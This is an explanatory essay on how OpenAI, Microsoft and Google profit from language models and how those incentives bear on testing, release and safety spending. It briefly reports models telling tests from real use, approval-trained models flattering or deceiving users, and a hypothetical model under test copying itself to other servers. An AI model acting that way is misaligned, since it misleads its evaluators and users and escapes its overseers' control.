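# Commercial Incentives of Large AI Developers and the Ethics of Profiting from Large Language Models

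## The three companies and the cost of language models

A large language model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to produce and work with language. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot all depend on such models. The three companies earn money from them through subscriptions, usage fees and advertising, and by building them into older products such as search engines and office software. They also decide how thoroughly to test a model, when to release it and which uses to block. This raises the ethical questions of whether the money distorts those decisions and whether the companies earn it fairly. Both questions depend on what the models cost, because that determines how much a company has to earn and how soon.

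### Training a model and running it

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that set the strength of the connections between simple processing units arranged in layers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers arrive at these numbers. In the first stage, pre-training, the model predicts how a passage of text continues, an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly, and the cycle repeats over billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In the second stage, post-training, developers use smaller sets of examples and a system of rewards to train the model to answer questions and follow instructions. They then build a product around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with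 a chat window, filters and web access.

Running the model for users is called inference. The weights stay fixed, and the chips generate a reply one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. Each use of a language model costs money, whereas ordinary software costs almost nothing to supply to one more customer. Newer "reasoning" models cost more per question because they write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers therefore often charge by the token. In July 2026, OpenAI charged $1.20 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Luna and $12 for GPT-5.6 Terra, according to its *Building abundant intelligence* (2026).

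Training and running language models both require compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. *The finances of AI*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. OpenAI's finance chief wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) that the company was using about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Building that much capacity would cost roughly $70 billion at Epoch's estimate, but OpenAI rents nearly all of it. About half of the company's compute in 2025 went to research and training and half to serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

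Estimates of the cost of developing a model vary widely, mostly because they count different things. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system takes hundreds of millions of dollars. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $15 billion in total on research and development in 2025. Much of the gap is spending on experiments, including failed ones, because the final training run that produces a released model uses only a minority of a laboratory's research compute.

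Sevilla and colleagues also tried to work out whether a single generation of models pays for itself. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, have both suggested that it does. The researchers looked at the four months from August to December 2025, when GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model. OpenAI took in about $6 billion and spent about $4 billion on inference. Over the full year, nearly half of its inference spending went to serving people who paid nothing. Staff, marketing and administration used up most of the remaining $2 billion, and OpenAI then paid Microsoft a share of its revenue that press reports put at about 20%. OpenAI had also spent about $5 billion on research in the four months before the launch, so on these figures GPT-5 did not earn back its development costs.

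The estimate is rough because it rests on press reports, and its authors acknowledge that research spending can't be cleanly assigned to one model. The time limit on recovering that spending seems to come more from competition than from accounting. Google's Gemini 3 Pro arguably overtook GPT-5's base model within three months. A developer has to recover a very large outlay before customers move to a rival's model or to its own next one.

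### OpenAI, Microsoft and Google

Researchers and technology investors, including Altman and Elon Musk, founded OpenAI as a nonprofit laboratory in December 2015. OpenAI (2015) said its purpose was to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Donors committed $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. But by 2019 OpenAI was taking outside investment because, as its then technology chief Greg Brockman put it, its work "requires a lot of capital for computational power" (GamesIndustry.biz, *Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI*). It released ChatGPT in November 2022 and now operates through a for-profit company. It committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026 alone, which is fifty times the founding pledge.

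Microsoft, the maker of Windows and Office, also runs Azure, one of the largest cloud businesses, which rents out computing power. In July 2019 it announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI and an exclusive computing partnership (Microsoft, 2019). Besides a stake, the deal brought Microsoft a prominent cloud customer, because OpenAI would train and run its software on Azure (Bass, 2019). Microsoft has since built OpenAI's models into its own products, so it is OpenAI's part-owner, its supplier and a seller of its technology. The exclusivity ended in April 2026, though Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner (Microsoft, 2026).

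Google owns most of the kinds of resources that OpenAI has to rent. It designs its own AI chips and runs them in its own data centres. It bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with its own research group in 2023 to form Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Google also has an established search business to protect, because a person who gets an answer from a chatbot has less reason to look at a page of links and advertisements. Search and related advertising brought in about half the revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). The accounts show no damage to that business so far. Search revenue grew 12% over the year, and Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, credited AI with increasing the number of searches.

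### Revenue, profit, cash and valuation

Revenue is what a company earns from its customers before costs, but companies can calculate it differently. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of certain sales of this kind (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). Both methods comply with American accounting rules.

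Profit is revenue minus costs, but different measures of profit subtract different costs. Gross profit subtracts only the direct cost of supplying the product, which for a language model is mainly inference. Operating profit also subtracts research, salaries and marketing. Net profit also accounts for taxes, interest and gains or losses on investments. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's operating profit rose 30% while its net profit fell 24%, largely because shares it held in other companies lost value.

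When a company buys a chip, it pays at once, but its accounts spread the cost over the years the chip will be in use. Alphabet made a net profit of $26 billion in that same quarter, yet its free cash flow (the cash from its operations minus spending on buildings and equipment) was minus $9.1 billion. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, put that spending at a record $51.4 billion.

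Annualised revenue is revenue from a recent period, often a month, projected over a full year. For a growing company, it is well above actual sales for the year. OpenAI ended 2025 with annualised revenue above $20 billion, but its sales for the year were about $13 billion.

A company's valuation is the price of the whole implied by the price of a part. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) valued Microsoft's stake of roughly 27% at about $135 billion, which implies a valuation of about $500 billion for OpenAI, though nobody had paid that amount.

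These numbers can move in different directions. For example, an invented company, Larkspur, sells a chatbot. In its first year an investor pays $100 million for a tenth of the company, and in its second year another pays $400 million for a tenth. Early in the second year Larkspur buys $90 million of chips that should last three years.

| Millions of dollars | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 300 |
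| Cost of running the model | 60 | 180 |
| Research, salaries, marketing | 90 | 250 |
| Chip cost charged to the year | 0 | 30 |
| Operating loss | 50 | 160 |
| Cash outflow, with chips paid in full | 50 | 220 |
| Valuation | 1,000 | 4,000 |

Revenue has tripled and the valuation has quadrupled, while the loss has more than tripled. If Larkspur had $40 million in sales in the last December, it can also advertise annualised revenue of $480 million. None of this is deceitful. The second investor is paying for a share of profits that may come later, and the rise in gross profit from $40 million to $120 million is some reason to expect them.

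OpenAI was in a similar position in late 2026. Landymore (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that its revenue grew by about half between the second and third quarters, but its operating loss still rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. Investors have tolerated such losses before; Sevilla and colleagues cite the taxi company Uber, which accumulated a deficit of $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year. The comparison holds only if revenue eventually outgrows the cost of developing new models, and nobody yet knows whether it will. Until then, OpenAI has to keep persuading investors to cover the difference, whereas Google can pay for much of its research with money from search.

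### Incentive, motive and outcome

A commercial incentive is anything in a company's situation that makes one choice more profitable than another, whatever its staff intend. A motive is what a particular person wants, and an outcome is what happens in the end. People often infer one of these from another, but such inferences are usually weaker than they seem.

OpenAI's 2015 founding statement was largely a claim about incentives. OpenAI thought it could focus better on doing good if its research was free of financial obligations. When donations could no longer cover the cost of compute, it took on investors and obligations to them. This changed OpenAI's situation, even if everyone there still wanted exactly what they had wanted in 2015.

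Suppose a developer has a model ready to release in March, but its largest customer, a bank, refuses to renew a $200 million contract unless outside testers get eight more weeks, so the developer waits. In the sixth week, the testers find a way to make the model reveal confidential records, and engineers fix it. The delay was a safe choice with a good outcome, but the reason for it was commercial. The motives might also have been mixed, if the chief executive cared only about the contract while the head of security had been asking for the same delay since January.

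The company's reason for fixing the flaw matters a great deal for predicting its next decision, though it hardly matters to the people whose records stayed private. A defender of the company could add that a contract is more dependable than good intentions, since kind-hearted managers leave. But if the bank had wanted the model in February, the same incentive would have led the company to cut the testing short. The bank also asked for tests of its own concerns, and it had no particular reason to pay for a check on whether the model could help a stranger build a weapon.

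Evidence about real companies seldom separates these things so clearly. GPT-5 used less compute in its final training than its predecessor GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI judged that OpenAI had "likely" decided against a longer effort because of strong market pressures. That inference is reasonable given the company's situation, but it does not establish what anyone at OpenAI wanted, and a shorter training run is not necessarily less safe.

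### The decisions at stake

A safety decision is one of the following kinds of choice. Incentives can affect these choices because each one uses compute, takes time or reduces sales.

- What to test. Developers check before release whether a model can assist with cyberattacks or biological weapons, for example. The work has become harder, Bengio and colleagues report, because models more often distinguish a test from real use.
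- When to release, and in what form. GPT-5 and the products sold alongside it brought in about $1.5 billion a month. A month's delay would cost less than that, since the older models would go on selling, but it would cost something. A company can also publish a model's weights for anyone to download, after which it cannot take them back.
- Which safeguards to add. These include training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering what goes in and comes out, and monitoring use after release. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A filter that is too strict also turns away harmless customers.
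- What to spend on safety research. The chips that it needs could instead train the next model or serve paying users, and Friar calls compute "the scarcest resource in AI".
- When to stop, whether by withdrawing a product, pausing training or leaving a model unbuilt. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, meaning rules on which dangerous abilities they test for and what they must do on finding them. Most such commitments are voluntary, so the company that would lose the sales usually judges for itself whether a model has crossed the line.

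## How Microsoft, OpenAI and Google gain from language models

A company gains from language models if it is better off than it would have been without them. Profit is the most familiar gain, but a company can also own shares that rise in value or keep customers who would otherwise have left. OpenAI's operating losses currently exceed its revenue, yet Microsoft, its main cloud supplier, took in about $10 billion from it in a single quarter. The ethical questions about this money depend partly on who receives it and for what.

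### Forms of gain

The simplest source of gain is sales. A person pays a monthly subscription, or a business pays by the token to build a model into its own product. Advertisers pay for users' attention, so the product can be free to users. Cloud providers rent computing power to firms that train or run models, and they collect the rent whether or not the models turn out well. Under a revenue share, one company pays another a fixed percentage of its sales. A shareholding is a claim on a company's future profits, and its price can rise years before the company makes a profit.

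A company can also use language models to protect an older business. Suppose a search company earns $100 million a year and would fall to $70 million if its users left for chatbots. It adds AI answers at a cost of $10 million and holds its revenue at $95 million. That leaves it with $85 million, which is $15 million more than it would have had without the AI answers. This gain is harder to see because the accounts show only that sales fell and costs rose, which makes the AI look like a mistake.

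| Form of gain | OpenAI | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales to users and businesses | Main source | Copilot; models sold through Azure | Gemini; models sold through Google Cloud |
| Advertising | A newer source | Minor | Largest source of revenue, mostly through search |
| Cloud rental | Pays it | Large, with OpenAI as a major customer | Large and growing fastest |
| Revenue share | Pays it | Receives it from OpenAI | Not a significant source |
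| Shareholdings | Sells its own shares to raise money | About 25% of OpenAI | Stakes in Anthropic and other companies |
| Protecting an older business | None to protect | Office and Windows | Search |

### OpenAI's sales and losses

OpenAI depends more on selling access to its models than the other two do. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that the company's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times the figure of a year earlier. Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, or $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, compared with about $1.50 in the second quarter, so the loss is growing more slowly than revenue. Annualised revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of September. OpenAI is a private company, and the press obtained these figures from investor documents and unnamed people.

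An "adjusted" figure leaves out some costs, commonly the cost of paying staff in shares. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 15% in the same quarter, even though it had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of about $17 billion. Still, the gap between Anthropic's 15% and OpenAI's minus 109% is too wide for accounting choices to explain, which suggests that a company can sell language models without losses on OpenAI's scale.

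OpenAI's recent growth came from new models, a push into AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks for customers) and aggressive price cuts, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Investors are in effect paying for those price cuts. OpenAI's adjusted operating losses came to $21 billion from April to September 2026. In November 2026 it was completing a funding round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, about two and a half times the one implied in October 2025, and had already collected the first $11 billion from the round.

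### Microsoft's income from OpenAI

In its financial year to June 2026, Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI, including the revenue share. That was about 7% of Microsoft's total revenue of $331 billion. The proportion rose to about 11% in the September 2026 quarter, when Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI was $10 billion. Bishop (2026) points out in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that this was more than Microsoft made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows PC licensing and Surface devices.

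These sums are revenue, and Microsoft has to spend heavily to earn them. The servers, network equipment and software on its books had cost $216 billion by June 2026, up from $133 billion a year earlier, though OpenAI is only one of the customers using them. Microsoft can afford this more easily than OpenAI. It kept about half of its revenue as operating profit in the September quarter and still had $18.6 billion of free cash flow, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*.

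OpenAI also contracted in October 2025 to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services from Microsoft, equal to five years of OpenAI's revenue at the September 2026 rate. By the end of December 2025, Microsoft's backlog of signed orders from business customers had grown 110% in a year, to $625 billion. OpenAI's commitment could account for as much as three quarters of that increase of about $327 billion.

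The drawback for Microsoft is that it depends heavily on one customer. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, reports an analysis of company filings that traced about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue to OpenAI. At the end of June, OpenAI still owed Microsoft $6.0 billion for services already supplied. That debt is not alarming for a customer buying on this scale, but OpenAI pays partly with investors' money, and Microsoft would soon be affected if they stopped providing it.

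Microsoft's stake in OpenAI could be worth far more than a year of cloud sales. A quarter of a company valued at $1.25 trillion is about $310 billion, before any dilution from the new funding round. Microsoft had committed $13 billion and paid in $11.9 billion by June. However, nobody has offered $310 billion for the stake, and Microsoft doesn't value it this way in its accounts. Each quarter, Microsoft works out what it would receive if OpenAI distributed its net assets at book value, and reports the change as a gain or a loss. On this method, all the holdings that Microsoft accounts for as significant stakes in other companies, including OpenAI, came to $12 billion.

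Microsoft's reported gains and losses on its OpenAI stake are a poor measure of how OpenAI is doing. The stake reduced Microsoft's net profit by $3.1 billion in the September 2025 quarter, as CIO Dive reported, and raised it by $7.6 billion in the next quarter. Most of that year's gain came from OpenAI's restructuring in October, when the company turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns). Microsoft had not sold its stake, and OpenAI was still losing money.

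### Google's cloud, search and shareholdings

Google's clearest gain comes from its cloud business, which rents out compute and sells access to Gemini. The cloud business's revenue rose 103% from a year earlier to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its operating profit tripled to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua. That one quarter's profit was slightly more than OpenAI's loss. Google Cloud also sells ordinary storage and software, so not all of this money comes from language models, but business demand for AI drove much of the growth.

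The evidence on search is less favorable to Google. Revenue growth slowed from 19% in the first quarter of 2026 to 17% in the second and 12% in the third, below the 15% analysts had expected for that quarter. Gerut quotes one portfolio manager who described a fear of "AI cannibalizing the franchise". Pichai's claim that AI makes people search more is compatible with the same numbers. Neither side can observe how search would have done without Gemini, so neither can establish how much Gemini is protecting Google.

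Alphabet is spending cash faster than its business brings it in. Its capital spending more than doubled in a year, and it expects to spend $200 billion in 2026 and $300 billion in 2027. In June 2026 it raised $84.8 billion by selling new shares, so Google now relies on outside investors as well as search revenue. Those investors can be impatient. Alphabet's shares fell more than 11% in the hours after it published the third-quarter results, even though operating profit rose.

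Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on its shareholdings in that quarter, compared with a gain of $10.7 billion in the same quarter of 2025. One analyst attributed the loss to Alphabet's stake in SpaceX and called it "accounting noise". The loss is a poor guide to what Google gains from language models. Alphabet's stake in Anthropic is more relevant, because Alphabet benefits from it when a direct competitor of Gemini does well.

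### The contract between Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI have rewritten their agreement several times. In January 2025, Microsoft (2025) described a contract running to 2030. It said that Microsoft could use OpenAI's technology in Copilot, that OpenAI's API was exclusive to Azure, and that the two companies shared revenue. An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send requests to a model. OpenAI announced new terms in October 2025, and Microsoft announced an amended version in April 2026. Several terms depended on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do most kinds of work as well as people can.

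| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where OpenAI can sell | API only on Azure until AGI, except for US national security customers; other products on any cloud | Everything on any cloud, but normally on Azure first |
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until an expert panel confirms AGI | The same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of technical progress |
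| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue | None |
| Cloud purchases | A further $250 billion of Azure; Microsoft gives up its right of first refusal | Microsoft remains the primary cloud partner |
| Microsoft's shareholding | About 27% | Microsoft remains a major shareholder |

Microsoft gained from controlling access to OpenAI's models while it had exclusivity on the API. A business that kept its data with Amazon still had to use Azure to connect its software to the models. But over three years, businesses bought more access from OpenAI directly than from Microsoft, as The Information found in *Microsoft Has Generated More Than $30 Billion in Revenue From OpenAI's Technology, Spending*, so the right was less lucrative than it sounds. Under the April terms, OpenAI gains from being available everywhere. Windows Central quotes a memo in which OpenAI described demand since its $50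 billion agreement with Amazon in February 2026 as "frankly staggering". Microsoft keeps a head start on new products only if Azure can support them, so it has a reason to have capacity ready on release day.

The licence lets Microsoft put OpenAI's models into products it already sells to hundreds of millions of people, without having to develop equivalents. Microsoft can also modify the technology, and on an earnings call in spring 2026 it said it was building on OpenAI's intellectual property to "lower COGS", the cost of goods sold. It therefore gains from distributing the models widely and running them cheaply. The licence is no longer exclusive, so OpenAI can offer similar rights to Microsoft's competitors. Microsoft has been free since October 2025 to pursue AGI alone or with others, and it has begun selling its own models.

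Because Microsoft takes a share of OpenAI's revenue rather than its profit, it gains when OpenAI sells more, even if OpenAI makes no profit on those sales. Suppose OpenAI sells $100 of access that costs $85 to supply. With a 20% share of revenue, Microsoft receives $20 and OpenAI loses $5. With a 20% share of profit, Microsoft would receive $3 and OpenAI would keep $12. The revenue share therefore leaves OpenAI less to spend on anything that raises the cost of a sale, which could include faster replies or a more careful safety filter.

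Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has published the percentage of revenue that OpenAI pays Microsoft. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts it at 20% of total revenue in *OpenAI 20% Revenue Share to Microsoft*, in line with press reports. Microsoft has confirmed that there is a cap on the payments but not how high it is. The $38 billion figure comes from a report in The Information on May 11, 2026, which relied on one person with knowledge of the arrangement. Palyekar (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* that Reuters could not immediately verify it.

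If both figures are right, OpenAI will reach the cap once the sales that count toward it total $190 billion. After that, Microsoft will receive no revenue share from further OpenAI sales, though those sales may still bring it cloud rent and a higher share price. Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* gives an estimate that the cap could save OpenAI $97 billion through 2030. This implies uncapped payments of $135 billion, which is 20% of $675 billion in sales. The saving depends on that sales forecast, and OpenAI will save nothing if its payments never reach the cap.

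The AGI terms show how a contract can tie money to a technical judgement. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* reports that under the older agreement, OpenAI's board alone could declare that AGI had arrived, and Microsoft then risked losing access to later models. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare early, and Microsoft had one to object. The October terms gave the decision to an independent panel, but the revenue share still ended once the panel confirmed AGI, so both companies kept a large financial stake in the decision. The April terms made the payments independent of technical progress, which removes most of the reward for exaggerating or playing down what a model can do, at least between these two companies. This change, which came out of a negotiation over money, probably has the most direct bearing on honest testing.

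OpenAI's commitment to buy $250 billion of Azure services gives both companies an incentive to expand. Microsoft has to build enough data centres to deliver the services, and OpenAI has to find enough revenue or investment to pay for them. The size of that bill gives OpenAI a continuing reason to grow, whatever its managers think of the pace.

### Where a $20 subscription goes

Suppose a person pays OpenAI $20 for a month of ChatGPT. At the reported 20% revenue share, Microsoft receives $4 and OpenAI keeps $16. But OpenAI's costs in the third quarter averaged $2.09 per dollar of revenue, or $41.80 for this subscriber. If those costs include Microsoft's $4, the other $37.80 goes to compute, research, salaries and everything else. The subscriber covers $20 of the total, and investors cover the remaining $21.80.

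Microsoft also receives part of the $37.80, as cloud rent. It took in about $10 billion from OpenAI in a quarter when OpenAI's own revenue was about $10 billion, so on average it received about $20 for every $20 that OpenAI's customers paid. At the reported revenue-share percentage, roughly $4 of that would be revenue share and the other $16 would be mostly rent. This split is an inference, and 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) notes that the details of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI remain unclear.

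Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI can equal OpenAI's entire revenue because OpenAI spends about twice what it earns. OpenAI's revenue and its loss add up to costs of about $20.9 billion for the quarter, and a little under half of that went to Microsoft. Adding the two companies' revenues together therefore doesn't measure what the public spends on AI, because some of the same dollars appear in both. A small part of the money may have started at Microsoft, since an investment can return to the investor as cloud orders, which raises a question about competition.

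The $21.80 is an average, and OpenAI would not save that amount by turning the subscriber away, because much of its spending goes on developing future models and would be the same with one customer fewer. Suppose that answering this person's questions costs $8 a month. After Microsoft's $4, the subscription leaves $8 for research, so OpenAI is better off with the subscriber. It would lose money on a very heavy user who costs $25 a month to serve. On the whole, though, the company's losses give it a reason to look for more customers, because each ordinary one helps cover the cost of research.

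### Whether a company that makes losses can profit

Defenders of OpenAI sometimes answer the charge of profiteering by pointing out that it has never made a profit. This is true of its accounts, and the argument has some force. On the figures above, investors cover slightly more of the average subscription's cost than the customer does, and many people use ChatGPT without paying. It is hard to argue that OpenAI currently charges its users as a whole more than its services cost.

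The answer works less well for the people and firms around the company. Take Larkspur, the invented chatbot company of the previous section. Its first investor paid $100 million for a tenth of the company. When the second investor bought newly issued shares at a valuation of $4 billion, the first investor's holding shrank to 9% and was worth $360 million. If the first investor sells at that price, it makes $260 million from a company that has lost $210 million in two years. That money comes from the buyer of the shares, who may also profit if Larkspur later succeeds but bears the loss if it closes.

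OpenAI's shareholders are in the first investor's position while the valuation holds. Most of their gain exists only on paper, and anyone who invests at a valuation of $1.25 trillion could still lose a great deal. Staff are more secure because they have already received their salaries, although part of their pay is in shares. Suppliers have gained the most reliably. If OpenAI failed, Microsoft would lose its shareholding, the unpaid bills and future orders, but it would keep the money it had already collected. The Information estimated that services related to OpenAI's technology had brought Microsoft new revenue worth more than twice its investment in OpenAI. Because that figure is revenue, not profit, it overstates the return on the investment, but Microsoft has not had to wait for OpenAI to become profitable.

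Users also gain, although their gain does not appear in any company's accounts. By the usual economic measure, someone who would pay $50 a month for ChatGPT but pays $20 is $30 better off each month. The strongest defence of the companies is that investors who knew the risks are paying for a service that many people value at more than its price. A critic can accept this and still object that low prices may not last once customers depend on the product, or that the bargain leaves out people who never used it.

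People can make large private gains from OpenAI even while the company loses money. Losing money does not free it from commercial pressure. Because it cannot fund itself from profits, it has to satisfy both its customers and the people who will fund its next year, who mainly want to see growth.

### What each form of gain rewards

A company that charges per token earns more when customers use its models more. If a customer's software sends twice as many requests, the bill doubles. With a flat subscription, the customer pays the same $20 however much they use the product, and every extra answer costs the company money. The most profitable subscriber is one who values the product enough to renew but uses it lightly. Advertising brings in more money when visits are frequent and long, so a company that depends on it may design its product to encourage them.

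Businesses that build a model into their own products also pay for reliability. An insurer that uses a model to sort claims needs it to be available all day and to treat the same claim the same way each time. If the model fails, the insurer can switch to another provider. Of the ways developers profit from models, this one most clearly rewards testing for failures that a paying customer would notice.

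In October 2025 Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that Azure had been short of capacity and that revenue "could be higher", according to CIO Dive. The most direct way for a cloud company to earn more was therefore to build more capacity. A cloud company needs its servers to be reliable, but it earns the same rent from a carefully tested model as from a careless one, unless a scandal drives the customer out of business. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue likewise doesn't depend on how OpenAI makes its sales. But Microsoft still has reason to prefer selling its own products. If a Copilot customer who pays $20 switches to ChatGPT at the same price, Microsoft loses $20 of sales and gets back $4 through the revenue share, plus some rent.

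Shareholders profit from whatever raises investors' expectations, which in this industry is often speed. A developer that releases the best model shortly before a funding round can sell its shares at a higher price, while a developer that falls behind may have to accept less. A serious accident would also lower the price, and could do so quickly. Microsoft, with a stake worth perhaps $310 billion, would have more to lose than almost anyone.

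A company protecting an older business also has a reason to release products quickly, but only when a rival threatens to take its customers. As long as nobody offers a good substitute for search, Google gains little by adding an unreliable chatbot to its search engine and risks its reputation. Once a good substitute exists, Google could lose search revenue by waiting, so protecting that revenue becomes a reason to release the chatbot rather than hold it back.

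## When safety pays the company and when it does not

A company has a financial reason to prevent accidents that would cost it money. If a model gives a bank's customers wrong balances, the bank may cancel its contract, a regulator may fine the developer, and the customers may sue. Other accidents cost the developer little, because the harm falls on people who never dealt with the company. Economists call such a harm an externality, which is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the deal. A company that cares only about profit will pay to prevent the harms that would cost it money and ignore the rest.

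### Harms that return to the company

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) gives the example of an AI system that lets users create intimate images of people without their consent. The user gets the image and the developer may get a fee, while the person depicted suffers psychological and social harm. The report calls this a typical market failure because the developer's expenses do not reflect the full harm to society.

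The same report argues that companies also have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. If a chatbot's bad tax advice costs a million people $5 each, the total is $5 million, but hardly anyone will sue over $5. If a harm takes ten years to appear, the managers who released the model may have left. And if a criminal uses a model to write a convincing email, the victim usually can't tell which model wrote it. A catastrophe may be easy to trace, but a company cannot pay more in damages than it has.

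Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, sorts accidents by their size and by whether the victim is a customer. (Cristian Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the research.) The examples are his:

| | The victim is a customer | The victim is outside the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A user follows bad advice from a model | A model reproduces someone's copyrighted text |
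| Large and rare | A coding agent puts a bug into a customer's main system and causes widespread shutdowns | A model under test copies itself to other servers and commits major cybercrimes |

Trout thinks market pressure works best against small accidents that harm customers and worst against large accidents that harm outsiders. The coding agent is a mixed case because a shutdown at one business also harms that business's customers.

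Externalities can also be benefits. A developer that publishes a better way to detect dangerous requests helps its rivals and their users, who pay it nothing. Trout expects developers to spend too little on safety research, partly because the research costs a lot up front and others can copy the result.

### A delay that is worth $440 million

Suppose a company could delay a release by a month to do more testing. The delay would cost it $100 million and cut the chance of a serious incident from 4% to 2%. The incident would cost the company $2 billion and other people $20 billion. The delay is worth $40 million to the company (2% of $2 billion) and $440 million to everyone, including the company (2% of $22 billion). A company that maximises profit would skip the delay, saving itself $60 million but leaving everyone together $340 million worse off.

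The company would choose the delay only if it bore more than $5 billion of the loss, because 2% of $5 billion is $100 million. The $5 billion is a little under a quarter of the total loss, so making the company legally liable for even a modest part of the harm would change its decision.

The example leaves out the company's users, who also lose something by waiting. If the model has 100 million users and each would have gained more than $3.40 from the extra month, over and above the price, then releasing it at once is better for society as a whole. But many of those users would have a rival's model in the meantime, and some of the $100 million in lost sales would go to that rival, so society loses less from the delay than the company does.

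The probabilities are also much less certain in practice than here. If the delay cut the risk from 1% to 0.5%, it would be worth $110 million to everyone, barely justifying its cost, but only $10 million to the company. Reasonable people could disagree about whether to delay in that case, but under either estimate the company would clearly be better off financially if it didn't.

### The argument that profit promotes safety

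Many people in the industry think the market handles most of the safety problem by itself, because customers abandon unsafe products. This argument assumes that customers can observe how safe a model is, that they value safety, and that they can switch to a safer model. If all three assumptions are true, an unsafe developer loses sales, so even a greedy developer will invest in safety. Trout cites economists who have argued that market forces can partly or wholly replace liability law when the victims are customers, since people pay less for a product they expect to hurt them.

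Business customers fit the premises best because they can try a model on their own work and count the errors. But trials miss rare faults. If a model fails once in 100,000 requests, a trial of 1,000 requests has a 99% chance of missing the fault, while a business that sends a million requests a month will see about ten failures a month. Businesses also can't see much of what the developer does before release. Even policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test and monitor their models, according to Bengio and colleagues.

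Businesses clearly value the kinds of safety that save them money. Trout argues that unreliability has slowed the adoption of language models in high-stakes work such as core financial activities, and that a developer whose models stopped stating falsehoods as fact would gain a large advantage. He also reports that developers practically need general liability and cyber insurance before large businesses will buy from them. This is about the best recent evidence on what buyers reward, but it is thin. It concerns reliability and the ability to pay claims, and nobody seems to have measured how much more a business will pay for a model that is safer for people other than the buyer. OpenAI's growth through new models and price cuts suggests that buyers also reward capability and low prices, although they may have considered only models they already thought were safe enough.

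Businesses can switch models more easily now that OpenAI can sell on every cloud, but a business that has built its software around one model still has to adapt and retest that software before switching.

Consumers are in a weaker position. They notice when a chatbot is rude or obviously wrong, but someone who asks a medical question usually doesn't know enough to tell whether the answer is subtly wrong. In the economic models that Trout reviews, the less customers can tell about a product's safety, the less care companies take. A company's reputation can make up for some of this, but less so when there are many competitors or their products are similar.

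Consumers can also want things that are bad for them. Bengio and colleagues note that training a model too heavily on human approval can make it flatter or deceive people. Consumers who enjoy the flattery don't want to switch to another chatbot, even though switching is easy.

The premises of the commercial case for safety all fail for people who aren't customers. A person shown in a fake intimate picture didn't choose the model and has no subscription to cancel. Some customers, such as fraudsters, want the harmful ability and so prefer a model with weak safeguards. Honest customers may prefer one too after a filter wrongly blocks a few harmless requests. The market pressure that makes a model more reliable for its users can therefore weaken the safeguards that protect everyone else.

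The defender can fairly reply that safety and quality are hard to separate. A model that follows instructions dependably is more useful and also less likely to do damage, so some of the work that customers pay for protects strangers too. Profit-seeking of this kind also doesn't readily explain why developers' published safety frameworks deal mainly with catastrophic dangers such as biological weapons, which few customers pay them to prevent. Fear of scandal or regulation could explain this focus, and so could sincere concern. Bengio and colleagues found that the same frameworks give less attention to intimate images and unlawful surveillance, although those harms are already familiar.

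Developers share a reputation, which makes scandal a weaker deterrent. A disaster at one company would lower trust in all of them, so the company that caused it would bear only part of the lost business. Trout compares this to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

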